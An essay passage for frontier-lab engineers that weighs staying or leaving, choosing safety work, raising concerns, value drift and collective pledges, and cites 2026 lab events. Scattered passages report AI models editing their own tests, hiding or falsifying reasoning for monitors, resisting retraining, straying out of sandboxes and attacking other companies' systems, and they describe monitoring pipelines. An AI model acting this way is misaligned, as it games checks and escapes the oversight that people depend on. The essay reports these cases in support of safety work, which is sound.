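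The arithmetic favors staying, and engineers who stay should distrust it a little. It depends on the assumptions that an hour of safety work is pure gain and that the engineer will actually do it. Engineers will usually put a launch deadline ahead of a side project that no manager is waiting for. An engineer who wants the arrangement to last needs a named project, a manager who counts it in performance reviews, and someone on a safety team who will notice if nothing arrives. A few months of this work also gives that team a reason to support a transfer.

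Evaluations are a natural place to start for someone who builds training tasks, because the skills are almost the same. Anthropic, for example, advises its outside testers to check that the model can solve a task, since agents given an impossible one often look for ways around it and stray outside the test. It also advises them to let the model try to break out of its sandbox under close supervision before the real evaluation begins, and to give it instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than assure it that it has no access. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told they were offline when they weren't, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they were attacking were real.

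Much safety work remains. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly its models could misbehave. It has since added new tests, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

Monitoring AI models suits infrastructure engineers. At OpenAI, small programs called classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious breach and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

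All this adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses. An engineer who is good at efficiency could try to halve that overhead, which would give managers less reason to switch the monitoring off when chips are scarce. But it would also free about 8% of the combined computing power for other work, and a frontier lab would use much of that to build better models. The monitoring is probably worthwhile, and the example shows how hard it is to find a safety project with no effect on capabilities.

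Engineers can do some useful safety work without starting a new project. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left the flaws in training for longer. An engineer who owns an environment can take such warnings seriously and fix the problem the same week. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledges that many of its goals will need large company-wide efforts, so an engineer there can cite it when asking for time for safety work.

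### Declining projects

An engineer can also refuse particular work. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, has proposed a pledge for people in his position that begins "i will not work on capabilities". Those who take it promise to consider whether each project does more good than harm, even if the company calls it safety work, and to work only on those that do. They acknowledge that capabilities work, or fake safety work, might bring faster promotion and more respect, and they promise to resist that temptation. In a later addition, they promise to stay in touch with people outside the frontier labs whose opinions on safety they respect, and to let those people criticise their plans.

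Gao, a safety researcher, says he never officially took a pledge but roughly followed these rules throughout his five years at OpenAI and means to continue. He has lost some opportunities as a result. He has avoided projects that would directly make RLHF work better, and work on making assistants helpful, honest and harmless. The closest he came was studying what goes wrong when a model is optimized too hard against a reward model, so that the score keeps rising after the answers stop improving. He thinks some safety work at labs is worth doing but that the average project is probably harmful.

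Some people object that the pledge is too weak, because safety staff help the company build stronger models no matter what work they refuse. Others find it too strict. They would choose the project with the greatest overall benefit, counting any boost to capabilities against it, which allows a very valuable project with some bad side effects. This looser rule is risky because people tend to overestimate the good they do and underestimate the side effects. A flat refusal leaves less room for these errors, but it also gives people a motive to persuade themselves that their favourite project isn't capabilities work.

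A capabilities engineer can't take Gao's pledge without changing jobs, but can adapt it. They might refuse to work on training efficiency or on systems meant to automate AI research, and tell their manager so before the next round of assignments. The company may give the project to someone else, so refusing achieves most when few colleagues have the skills to do it. The manager may also insist, so it is better for the engineer to know in advance whether they would give in or risk losing the job.

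### Does lab safety work excuse the race?

Joe Rogero, who wrote the forum post advising engineers against joining any frontier lab, makes no exception for safety research. He thinks that even if managers don't force safety researchers to do capabilities work, pressure within the company favours safety research that helps it keep scaling up its models, while the hard problems go unsolved. His examples include RLHF and scalable oversight, the use of AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. He includes scalable oversight because it relies on building AI as good as human researchers before anyone knows how to align it. Even a test for a dangerous ability can become a target for engineers who want the next model to score higher.

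Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, reaches the same conclusion. He doubts that researchers can invent general ways to contain these systems while other engineers keep making them more complex and connecting them to more of the world. He also points out that an employer under commercial pressure can order safety staff to do product work they never agreed to do. He had heard third-hand that Google was already doing this to DeepMind researchers, but he couldn't confirm it. In 2026, managers used the same power to move staff from product work to safety work, at least for a few months.

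Ellen's other charge is safety-washing, which means using safety work or language to make a company look more careful than it is. He argues that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. On this view, a brilliant safety researcher can do harm by making the company look respectable, even without making any model more capable. An engineer can test for this by asking whether the company would still fund the project if nobody outside heard about it, and whether any possible result would delay a launch.

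One reply is that a less skilled and less worried person would take the safety job instead, and the company would get nearly the same publicity but worse research. 80,000 Hours also rejected Ellen's conclusion at the time and still held that a lab job could be the best career step for some people.

The best reply is that some of the work demonstrably changes how models behave. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn the habit again. Rogero judges a lab by whether it can notice that its efforts are failing and stop, and he thinks every major lab fails this test. Anthropic's month-long freeze and OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its newest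 models are some evidence against his view. But both were short, and both companies then went back to building stronger models, as he would have predicted.

A harder problem for defenders of lab safety work is that the companies stopped because of visible failures. OpenAI paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face and after early signs that its next model might be dangerous. If safety researchers had prevented the attack by patching the behaviour without solving the underlying problem, the training might have continued. One of the anonymous experts warned in 2023 that a pure gain in safety could hide evidence of later danger or encourage a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

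Nobody should want more attacks for the sake of the warning, because the next one may do much worse damage. But the argument favours some safety jobs over others. Evaluations, monitoring and incident investigations reveal problems and give managers and regulators a reason to stop. Work that makes a model behave well in ordinary use, without showing whether it would behave well when it mattered, is more likely to give false comfort. It is also the work that customers pay for. An engineer who takes Rogero and Ellen seriously but still wants to stay should choose the first kind of job, preferably one whose results go to people outside the company.

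### Staying and working badly

*OpenAI employees*, a forum post from about March 2026, urged OpenAI's staff to stay and do their jobs badly. It appeared after the company took on military work that, according to the post, Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds. The post suggested that staff overlook bugs, skip reviewing AI-written code, sit happily through pointless meetings and practise office politics. It said they could easily find another job if the company eventually fired them.

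Many commenters objected that an employee who secretly works against the company deceives the colleagues who rely on them, and could quit instead. One argued that people who do this once will find it hard to be trusted again, and may stop trusting themselves to keep an agreement. Defenders answered that employees sell their labour and don't promise to share the chief executive's goals, and that OpenAI had broken trust first by abandoning its charitable origins. They also distinguished sabotage, such as putting a hidden weakness into code, from working to rule, in which people do only what the contract requires.

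Working to rule can be honest, particularly if staff do it openly and together, but pretending to review code is dishonest and would achieve very little. In the earlier example of a lab with 1,000 researchers, someone who secretly halves their output delays the lab by only about two hours a year, even though the company doesn't know it needs to replace them.

An engineer who ignores bugs to slow a frontier lab down could easily make its models more dangerous as well, because they can't choose to ignore only the bugs that cause delays. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because a model might learn to hide what it is thinking. It traced the accident to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time.

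## Raising safety within a team

An engineer who stays can also try to change what the rest of the company does. This usually takes several people. A colleague agrees that something is wrong and helps demonstrate it, a manager makes time to deal with it, and whoever approves the launch or the training run changes the plan.

Suppose an engineer has a one-in-two chance of winning over the right colleague, then a one-in-three chance that the manager makes room, then a one-in-four chance that the launch slips by a week. All three happen one time in 24. A week has 168 hours, so each attempt delays the launch by seven hours on average, while an ordinary engineer's absence slows the lab by about three hours a year. These chances are guesses, and a launch that slips by a week rarely holds up research for a week. But the estimate also leaves out the many successful attempts that make the model safer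 without delaying anything.

### Where a concern gets stuck

Colleagues often agree with a safety concern and then do nothing. If ten people have noticed that a model cheats on its tasks, each can assume that someone else has reported it. It helps to ask one person to do one thing, such as rerun a test, instead of asking the whole team to care more.

Managers have deadlines, and they also worry that a safety change will break something else in the model. Rohin Shah, who heads the safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that the company has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once. The model has to follow instructions, run fast, handle many languages and behave safely. Improving one of these can damage others in ways nobody predicted, so the company makes only a few safety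 changes at a time, though its staff can think of many more.

Shah therefore advises people to treat an AI company as apathetic, even though he thinks it does care, and to spell out exactly what they want done and show why it won't hurt anything else. Filters outside the model are much easier to change than the weights, so a request for a new filter is more likely to succeed. He also says his team now needs people who will carry out obvious ideas more than it needs people with new ones, and that doing so takes more software engineering than it used to. Many capabilities engineers are good at this kind of work.

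Shah works for the company he describes. His advice fits small requests best, since a company isn't apathetic about a proposal to stop training its next model when it stands to lose a great deal of money.

An executive may share an engineer's worry about safety and still refuse a request to act on it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) described executives and researchers who believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone. An engineer can't remove that obstacle with a better memo, but requests that take a few days are much less likely to meet it than requests that take a few months.

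### Five ways to raise a concern

Design and launch reviews are a good place to raise a specific risk, because the people who can change the plan are already in the room. The engineer needs to describe a failure that others can picture, show some evidence, and propose a remedy that takes a known amount of time and money. Reviewers can act on a report that an agent sends email without asking and wrote to the wrong person in 4 of 200 tests, but a warning that it "could be dangerous" is too vague to act on. Changing the plan is easier at the design stage, because by the launch review the company has spent the money and told its customers. Even if the discussion is sympathetic, the attempt has worked only if the written plan changes and somebody checks the change before launch.

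Getting a permanent test adopted is even better. According to Shah, Google DeepMind checks before every launch whether a model will, for example, incite violence or help someone write a suicide note, and it won't launch the model if the results are bad enough. An engineer who adds a test and a pass mark to that list doesn't have to win the same argument again for the next model. Shah thinks the safety community puts too much weight on pre-launch evaluations in general, but he makes an exception for tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, because small changes in training can shift that tendency a lot between versions. Once a test is in place, the engineer should watch whether a bad result ever changes what the lab does.

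A memo suits a concern that involves several teams or takes more than a meeting to explain. It needs a reader with the power to grant the request, and the request should be on the first page. It helps to have a sceptical colleague criticise the draft. Detailed objections from someone who could grant the request, or a later plan that adopts part of the proposal, are much better evidence of success than approving emoji.

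Writing a memo can also get an engineer into trouble. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote one in 2023 arguing that the company did not protect its secrets well enough from foreign spies, and he later shared it with board members. He says that OpenAI formally warned him for this and, when it fired him in April 2024, told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. The stated reason was that he had shared a different document with outside researchers. An engineer should find out who is allowed to see a memo before bypassing a manager to send it, and should never send it outside the company without legal advice.

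Showing colleagues a worrying behaviour often works better than describing it. They need to be able to reproduce it, and they will want to know how often it happens and whether the prompt pushed the model into it. If a model misbehaves in one run in a hundred, an engineer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The demonstration has worked when a colleague reruns it, gets the same result and starts looking for the cause.

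Engineers who raise safety concerns should be careful not to overclaim. Shah has examined the published examples of models that lie and scheme, and he thinks most don't much resemble what people fear, a competent system pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, a model tried to protect its existing values from retraining, but he points out that training had arguably taught it to. Colleagues will make the same kind of objection, but they will find it hard to refute an engineer who claims only that the model altered its own tests in 3% of runs.

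A discussion group is slower. It needs a regular time, a few capabilities engineers who aren't already worried, and preferably someone senior. Defenders of safety jobs at labs argue that capabilities researchers take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with a worried colleague than if they only talk to one another. Remmelt Ellen, the critic of lab safety research, replied that he couldn't see when these conversations would turn into resistance. His doubt is reasonable for groups that only talk. A group is working if members start bringing problems from their own projects and some meetings end with a person agreeing to do something.

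Mentoring spreads ideas in a similar way. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, he had mentored about 50 people in four years, and about seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies. That is a lot of people for one mentor to reach, though these figures don't show how many decisions those seven have changed.

Formal reporting channels are for broken rules and for dangers that a manager has refused to deal with. A report needs to include dates, the names of the systems involved, and the relevant law or company policy. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send monthly updates to an employee who reports through their anonymous channel, and to share reports with directors and officers at least every quarter. The law doesn't cover most capabilities engineers, so they depend on company policy. A report has worked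 if someone investigates and the practice changes. Even a rejected report leaves a record that managers knew about the problem, which may matter to a court or regulator later.

### From a vague worry to a request

Suppose an engineer who builds reinforcement-learning tasks for a coding model feels that the company is "training these things faster than we understand them". That worry is too general for anyone to act on, so she looks for an example in her own work and remembers a run in which the model passed a test by editing it.

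She takes a random sample of 400 runs that earned full marks and reads through them with a colleague. In 12 of them, or 3%, the model had altered the tests. All 12 came from five environments in which the model has permission to change the test files. Making the files read-only would take about two days of work, and the engineer tries it in one environment to check that honest solutions still pass. She then writes to the person in charge of the next training run:

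> Maya owns these five environments and can make the test files read-only by Friday 4 December. I'll check 600 fresh runs by Wednesday 9 December. Any environment where the model still alters the tests stays out of the run that starts on Monday 14 December. Can you confirm by Tuesday?

Maya has already agreed to this. The person in charge has one small decision to make and knows what it will require. The engineer chose 600 runs because, if the model were still cheating 0.5% of the time, that many runs would show no cheating only about one time in twenty. The request has worked if the sample shows no cheating and the fix is in place on 14 December. If Maya gets busy and the environments go into the run unrepaired, the request has failed, and the engineer will know by that same day.

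This request does little to address the original worry, and it makes the model more useful as well as safer. But she can use what it found to support a larger request. She can now tell the head of reinforcement learning that 3% of the sampled successes were fake and nobody had noticed, and ask for a named person to audit a sample of every environment before each large run, with the power to remove the ones that fail. That would limit how fast the company trains, and it would be much harder to win.

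### Saying it in public while staying

In 2025 Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau asked more of worried lab employees. On the forum LessWrong they argued that many people who join labs to reduce the risk would privately prefer an international ban on building AI more capable than people. They wanted those employees to say so publicly and press their company to let others do the same without retaliation. An employee could keep working, and promise to compete hard for as long as the race lasts, while still supporting a halt for everyone. Bagiński and Buteau reasoned that no government or company will count on a joint halt until it knows that others want one, and that insiders' silence makes this harder to know.

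They also wanted their community to be deeply sceptical of the motives of people who join a lab and keep quiet. One lab employee called this a threat, and another commenter expected such a norm to pressure people into stating more extreme views than they really held.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose pledge against capabilities work came up earlier, replied that racing to superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Several other lab employees said they supported some kind of ban or pause. An OpenAI colleague of Gao's opposed a pause but thought it important that he could speak his mind.

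Nanda refused because he thought a ban had no realistic chance, and that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the lab and reduce his influence there. He particularly feared that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. To shift opinion inside a lab, he would rather circulate an internal memo or post the most convincing examples of frightening AI behaviour in the channels everyone reads.

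Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the other side. He argued that policymakers can't tell whether the danger is real, partly because people at the labs never say that the world would be better off without the race. He said several elected officials had reacted this way when he spoke to them. People at the labs may each have a good reason to protect their influence, but together they leave the public with a false picture.

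Nanda doubted that a few more people speaking up would matter, and said he would be shocked if anyone could find more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, who would do so. Soares thought that even 12 respected people speaking up inside one lab would change what their colleagues felt able to say, and might eventually allow the head of the lab to speak up too.

The two disagreed less by the end. Soares accepted that, for a little-known researcher, a brave attempt to change the internal culture is probably worth more than a public statement. Nanda conceded that people who hear him in an interview may wrongly think he is speaking his whole mind. They still differed over companies that let only careful staff talk to the press. Nanda considered this normal for a large company and a poor guide to how it handles safety. Soares thought that a researcher who lost permission to give interviews for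 calling the race reckless should fight the decision, and consider leaving if the company stood by it.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, used to agree with Nanda. He now thinks that most people in an organisation only track what everyone else seems to believe, so quiet influence achieves little in the long run and may even strengthen the taboo. He remembered being afraid to speak publicly at OpenAI even when he hardly cared whether he kept the job. He suggested looking for things to say that the company could not fire someone for without looking plainly unjust.

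The events of 2026 support Soares on some points. More than 1,100 lab employees signed the July letter on pacing AI, far more than Nanda's 50, although it asked for much less than a ban. Evan Hubinger said publicly that AI could kill everyone, and he still leads his team at Anthropic. But Anthropic may be unusually tolerant. In the 2025 discussion, a capabilities researcher at Anthropic said that he regularly told colleagues he supported a moratorium and suffered little socially for it, and that he wouldn't expect the same at other labs.

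Nanda's argument is also weaker for most capabilities engineers than for him. He has access to senior decision-makers that he could lose by speaking up. An engineer without that access risks less, and colleagues can't dismiss the warning as part of a safety researcher's job. It makes sense for that engineer to start with colleagues and internal channels, and to say the same thing to anyone outside who asks.

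### What pressure from staff has changed

By November 2026, employees were arguing about whether their companies could release their newest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be made safe enough for the public. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted their companies to stop training new models. According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

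One proposal was to keep such models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse, but the company would still be running a system it can't reliably control, and could use it to build the next one. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and said they feared profit would take priority. In reply, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Mills doesn't trace either decision to pressure from staff. On 18 November, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had also explained its training pauses and said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal safety standards.

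Staff may still have had influence. Employees write the safety standards and run the tests, and a company would rather credit its own policy than a staff revolt. But outsiders can't check, because the sources are anonymous and the models are secret. After the report appeared, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Going to a journalist got them a congressman's attention within a day, which their internal complaints had not done.

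In the clearest case of staff changing a decision, Anthropic discarded three days of training because employees noticed a model's notes to an imaginary reviewer. Colleagues could see the evidence for themselves, and the fix set training back by days rather than months. The longer pauses of 2026 followed attacks on other companies' systems, so it is hard to know how much the staff's arguments contributed.

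OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how a much larger request can fail even after the company agrees to it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced the team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Few requests could have had more support inside the company, since Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, sat on OpenAI's board. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never came close to getting this share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote when he resigned that month that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into the four-year period.

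The promise was vague, which made it easy to break. According to Fortune's sources, nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20%, or whether the team would get it evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. It was also smaller than it sounded, because if a company triples its computing power, a fifth of the original amount is less than 7% of the new total. A team negotiating such a promise should ask for a specific number of chips each quarter, and for someone outside the team to publish how many it received.

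Shah has a different objection to promises of this kind. He prefers that companies not bind themselves, because opinions about what is safe keep changing. A few years ago, safety researchers liked the idea of adding more writing about alignment to a model's training data to make it better at helping them. Many now want to filter that writing out, because it could teach a model to play a malicious AI or to evade its safeguards. An engineer who had won a permanent commitment to the first policy would now be trying to undo it. This is a good reason to attach review dates to technical rules, but a much weaker reason to leave a safety team's chip budget uncommitted, since the team can change its methods and still need the chips.

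### Value drift

The main danger of staying is that the engineer slowly stops wanting to change anything. This value drift is hard for the engineer to notice because each step seems reasonable. Someone joins to make the company safer, learns which arguments annoy people, saves their influence for an important occasion, and keeps putting off using it. Bagiński and Buteau describe an ambitious plan shrinking to the thought that somebody worse would otherwise have the job.

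A critic of OpenAI compared pressure from an employer to talking with someone who stands too close. Each time you step back, they step forward, until you either make a scene or accept the distance they want. In the same way, an engineer who began by asking how much a project would help safety ends up asking whether they are sure it could never help. The critic had a friend who thought hard before working at OpenAI and was satisfied that the work was good. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed.

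Experiments on self-serving bias show that a similar effect can appear within an hour. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, assigned one to each side, and paid them to reach a settlement. When people knew their side before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Apparently people who already knew their side read the evidence in its favour without meaning to.

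None of this measures how much lab employees' views drift. Nobody seems to have recorded their views when they joined and asked again years later. Stories from people who left are a biased sample, and those people also want the approval of their new colleagues. Some evidence suggests that working close to the models can also make people more worried. Samuel Marks says that senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more worried than junior ones, although that could be because the most worried people joined first. The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted by IBTimes UK, says that people he knows at the labs grew more concerned from June 2026 as they watched new models in tests.

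People also change their minds for good reasons. Shah thinks that catastrophic misalignment is possible but unlikely by default, partly because companies were training models on tasks that lasted a week at most, which should teach them to seek quick rewards rather than long-term power. Someone who disagrees can check that argument and dispute it. An engineer who has become less worried should also be able to give an argument that others can check, and should try it on a friend who owns no shares in the company. If the best explanation they can give is that their colleagues are thoughtful and nice, drift is more likely.

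The lawsuit experiment suggests settling one's standards before the pressure starts. Before their next promotion or share grant, an engineer can write down what would make them refuse a project or resign, such as the launch of a model that failed the company's own safety test. They can give a dated copy to someone outside the industry and agree on a day to go through it together. The list has to leave out confidential details. Savings help too, because an engineer who couldn't pay the rent after resigning will find reasons to reinterpret the list.

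Bagiński and Buteau suggest that engineers imagine their plan has failed, and ask how surprised they would be to find, two years from now, that they got along with everyone and pushed for safety less than they intended. Anyone who wouldn't be surprised at all should change the plan now. Bagiński and Buteau also advise people taking a job at a company they consider harmful to have others whose judgement they trust try hard to find flaws in their reasoning, because the idea of a good position inside a bad organisation is so attractive to people who want to do good.

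A record of safety requests is probably an engineer's best protection against drifting away from safety. For each request, the engineer notes what they asked for, whom they asked, when it was due, and what happened. After a year, a friend can read the list in five minutes, with confidential details left out. If it contains a dozen requests and no changed plans, the engineer has little influence in that job. If it contains no requests, they have probably drifted already.

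## Letters, conditional pledges and unions

An engineer whose requests repeatedly fail can look for colleagues who want the same thing. Acting together changes what they can achieve by either leaving or staying, because a hundred people are much harder to replace than one, and the lab may make concessions to keep them.

### What numbers change

Quitting has the least effect at a lab that can eventually replace everyone who leaves. Suppose such a lab has 1,000 researchers and can find ten suitable extra people a month. If one researcher leaves, the post stays empty for about three days. If 100 leave on the same day, the lab needs ten months to fill the last post, and the average post stays empty for five months.

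The lab loses about 500 person-months of work when the 100 leave together, compared with about 10 in total if they had left one at a time. If, as assumed earlier, 1% less labour means 0.5% less research, leaving together delays the lab by about a week instead of four hours. The real delay would probably be longer, because the people who would have trained the newcomers have left too.

A week's delay is enough for the 100 to bargain with. Suppose they threaten to leave unless the company runs a safety test that delays its next model by two days. Managers who care only about speed should agree once they think there is more than about a one-in-four chance that the researchers mean it. The researchers then get their test and keep their jobs, and the company keeps the people most likely to notice if the test goes badly. The same threat from a single researcher would fail, because losing one person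 would delay the lab by far less than two days.

### Ten engineers

Ten engineers might all want to stop work on the next model, though most of them won't do it alone. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must stop first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used such thresholds in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a very similar one doesn't. In this example, the ten thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

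The engineer with a threshold of 0 stops, but nobody follows, because everyone else needs at least two others to stop and sees only one. If all ten stopped on the same day, each would be joined by nine others, which is enough even for the most cautious.

A conditional pledge, a promise to act only if enough others do the same, can get them to stop together. Each engineer tells a trusted outsider, in confidence, how many others would have to stop before they would. The outsider finds the largest number n such that at least n engineers have thresholds of n − 1 or lower, and tells those n people to stop together. In this example n is 10, so ten people stop instead of one, without anyone having to change their mind.

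Such a group can also shrink quickly. If the three engineers with the highest thresholds decide never to stop, the other seven can still stop. But if the engineer who needed four others also drops out, the group falls from seven to four, because the two who needed five and six others no longer have enough.

The Anthropic capabilities researcher who told his colleagues he supported a moratorium had a threshold of this kind. He wrote in 2025 that his work was probably good on balance because he wanted Anthropic in particular to have more influence, though he considered the speed-up it caused a downside. If he thought large fractions of people at other labs felt the same way, he would "probably quit for decision theory reasons". He seems to have meant that when many people reason alike, each can treat their own choice as a guide to what the rest will do. He stayed because he didn't think meaningful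 groups elsewhere reasoned as he did, and he compared his situation to playing against "defect-bot", a player who betrays you whatever you do.

He may have been right about the other labs. But if 300 people there privately held the same view of him, they would all have kept working for the same reason. A confidential count would let them find out whether this was so.

### What a pledge leaves unsolved

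Pledges work for people who would rather stop once the others have stopped, a situation game theorists call an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a different game, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the other does. If one lab pauses, its rival can take its customers, so the rival has a reason to break its word. An engineer gains much less by continuing after all their colleagues have stopped, so a pledge among staff is easier to keep than one among companies.

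Some rivals will never sign. Suppose the staff of two leading labs stop work and a third lab, four months behind, takes no part. The stoppage delays progress by at most four months, until the third lab catches up, and then leaves the least cooperative company in front. The signers could make the third lab's participation a condition, but then its refusal would cancel the whole agreement. They could instead limit the stoppage to four months and use the time to press for a law that binds everybody.

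Signing is also easier than stopping work, so some signers may back out. If the plan needs 100 people and one signer in five backs out, an organiser who acts at 100 signatures will have only 80 people. Waiting for 125 signatures solves this if the guess of one in five is right. The pledge also has to name the work to be stopped, such as the next pretraining run, so that colleagues can check whether signers have stopped. A pledge to stop "capabilities work" invites an argument about whether each project counts.

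### Earlier refusals

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. Two years later physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began asking colleagues to promise that they would neither seek nor accept money from the program. By May 1986 about 3,700 professors and senior researchers and 2,800 graduate students and junior researchers had signed, including more than half of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The promise had no conditions. Most signers had other funding, so they could sign without waiting for one another.

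It didn't stop the programme. The budget more than doubled between 1985 and 1987, although in 1987 Congress gave about a third less than Reagan asked for. Most of the money went to defence companies and weapons laboratories, where few people had signed, and the programme's science office said it had far more university applicants than it could fund. The signers probably had more influence by telling Congress, as experts, that the shield wouldn't work than by withholding their labour.

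Google's staff had more success in 2018, when the company was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven to analyse drone footage with machine learning. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter demanding that it stop, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Andrias's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* concludes that the campaign worked and that employees across the industry learned from it. The campaign changed Google's decision, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped the ban on weapons from its principles.

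Staff tried again in early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to lift its limits on military use. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they wanted both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The signers understood the problem of the ten engineers, writing that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

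In April more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive to refuse all classified work. In May Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise, partly over the same issue. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google still made a deal letting the Pentagon put its AI to "any lawful use" in classified work, as did OpenAI and five other companies.

Google had more than 180,000 employees by then, so the April letter had the support of about 0.3% of them. Refusing had also become riskier for a company. The Trump administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for doing so, and several rivals were ready to take the work.

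OpenAI's staff made a much more successful threat in November 2023, to get their chief executive back. The board fired Sam Altman on Friday the 17th. By Monday morning employees were threatening to quit unless the directors resigned, and the signers of their letter included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. About 95% of the staff eventually signed, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Late on Tuesday the company announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

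Fortune (2023) credits Altman's return to the threat of a brain drain and to the decision by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to guarantee a job to anyone who left. That guarantee meant the staff risked very little. They also had a single demand, which the board could grant quickly, and many of them expected to make money from a share sale that Altman's departure had put in doubt. Engineers who threaten to leave over safety have no such guarantee. A donor could partly replace it by promising 100 people a year's pay of $300,000 each if they had to leave. That would cost $30 million if the threat failed and nothing if it succeeded.

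The episode should also lower hopes for staff power in general. The directors had the legal authority to overrule the chief executive for the sake of OpenAI's charitable mission, but the employees made that authority useless in four days.

### Pacing the Frontier

The July 2026 letter, Pacing the Frontier, asked for much less than any of these. Its signers asked the US government to support international work on technology and rules to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over AI research. Zvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and points out that the signers were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. He thinks this distinction, and the choice of "pacing" over "pause", allowed people who disagree about how large or how near the danger is to sign. The signers made no promises themselves, so the letter wasn't a conditional pledge.

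The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on GitHub. Willison records that the total later reached 1,324.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of all signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

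The 533 from Anthropic were roughly a tenth of its staff, and the 330 from OpenAI were at most about 7% of its staff. At least ten of the remaining 18 worked for Thinking Machines, Inherent, Microsoft or Amazon, so at most eight worked for Elon Musk's lab and all the Chinese labs combined.

Executives also signed, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). Leo Gao and Rohin Shah signed, as did Neel Nanda, who had refused to call publicly for a ban. Most signers didn't describe their work in detail, but at least seven at OpenAI said they worked on pretraining or reinforcement learning, so some capabilities engineers signed. The Anthropic researcher had said he would quit if large fractions of other labs felt as he did. The letter falls well short of that, since 7% of OpenAI signed and they asked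 only for the means to slow down in the future.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with the White House. Signing a petition that your employer helped write is safe, which probably explains much of the turnout. The letter is therefore better evidence of what staff believe than of what they would give up.

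Some signers resigned within weeks, including Jacob Coxon and Josh Engels, a Google researcher who left the same week as Coxon. After Coxon's thread, staff at several labs talked in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals.

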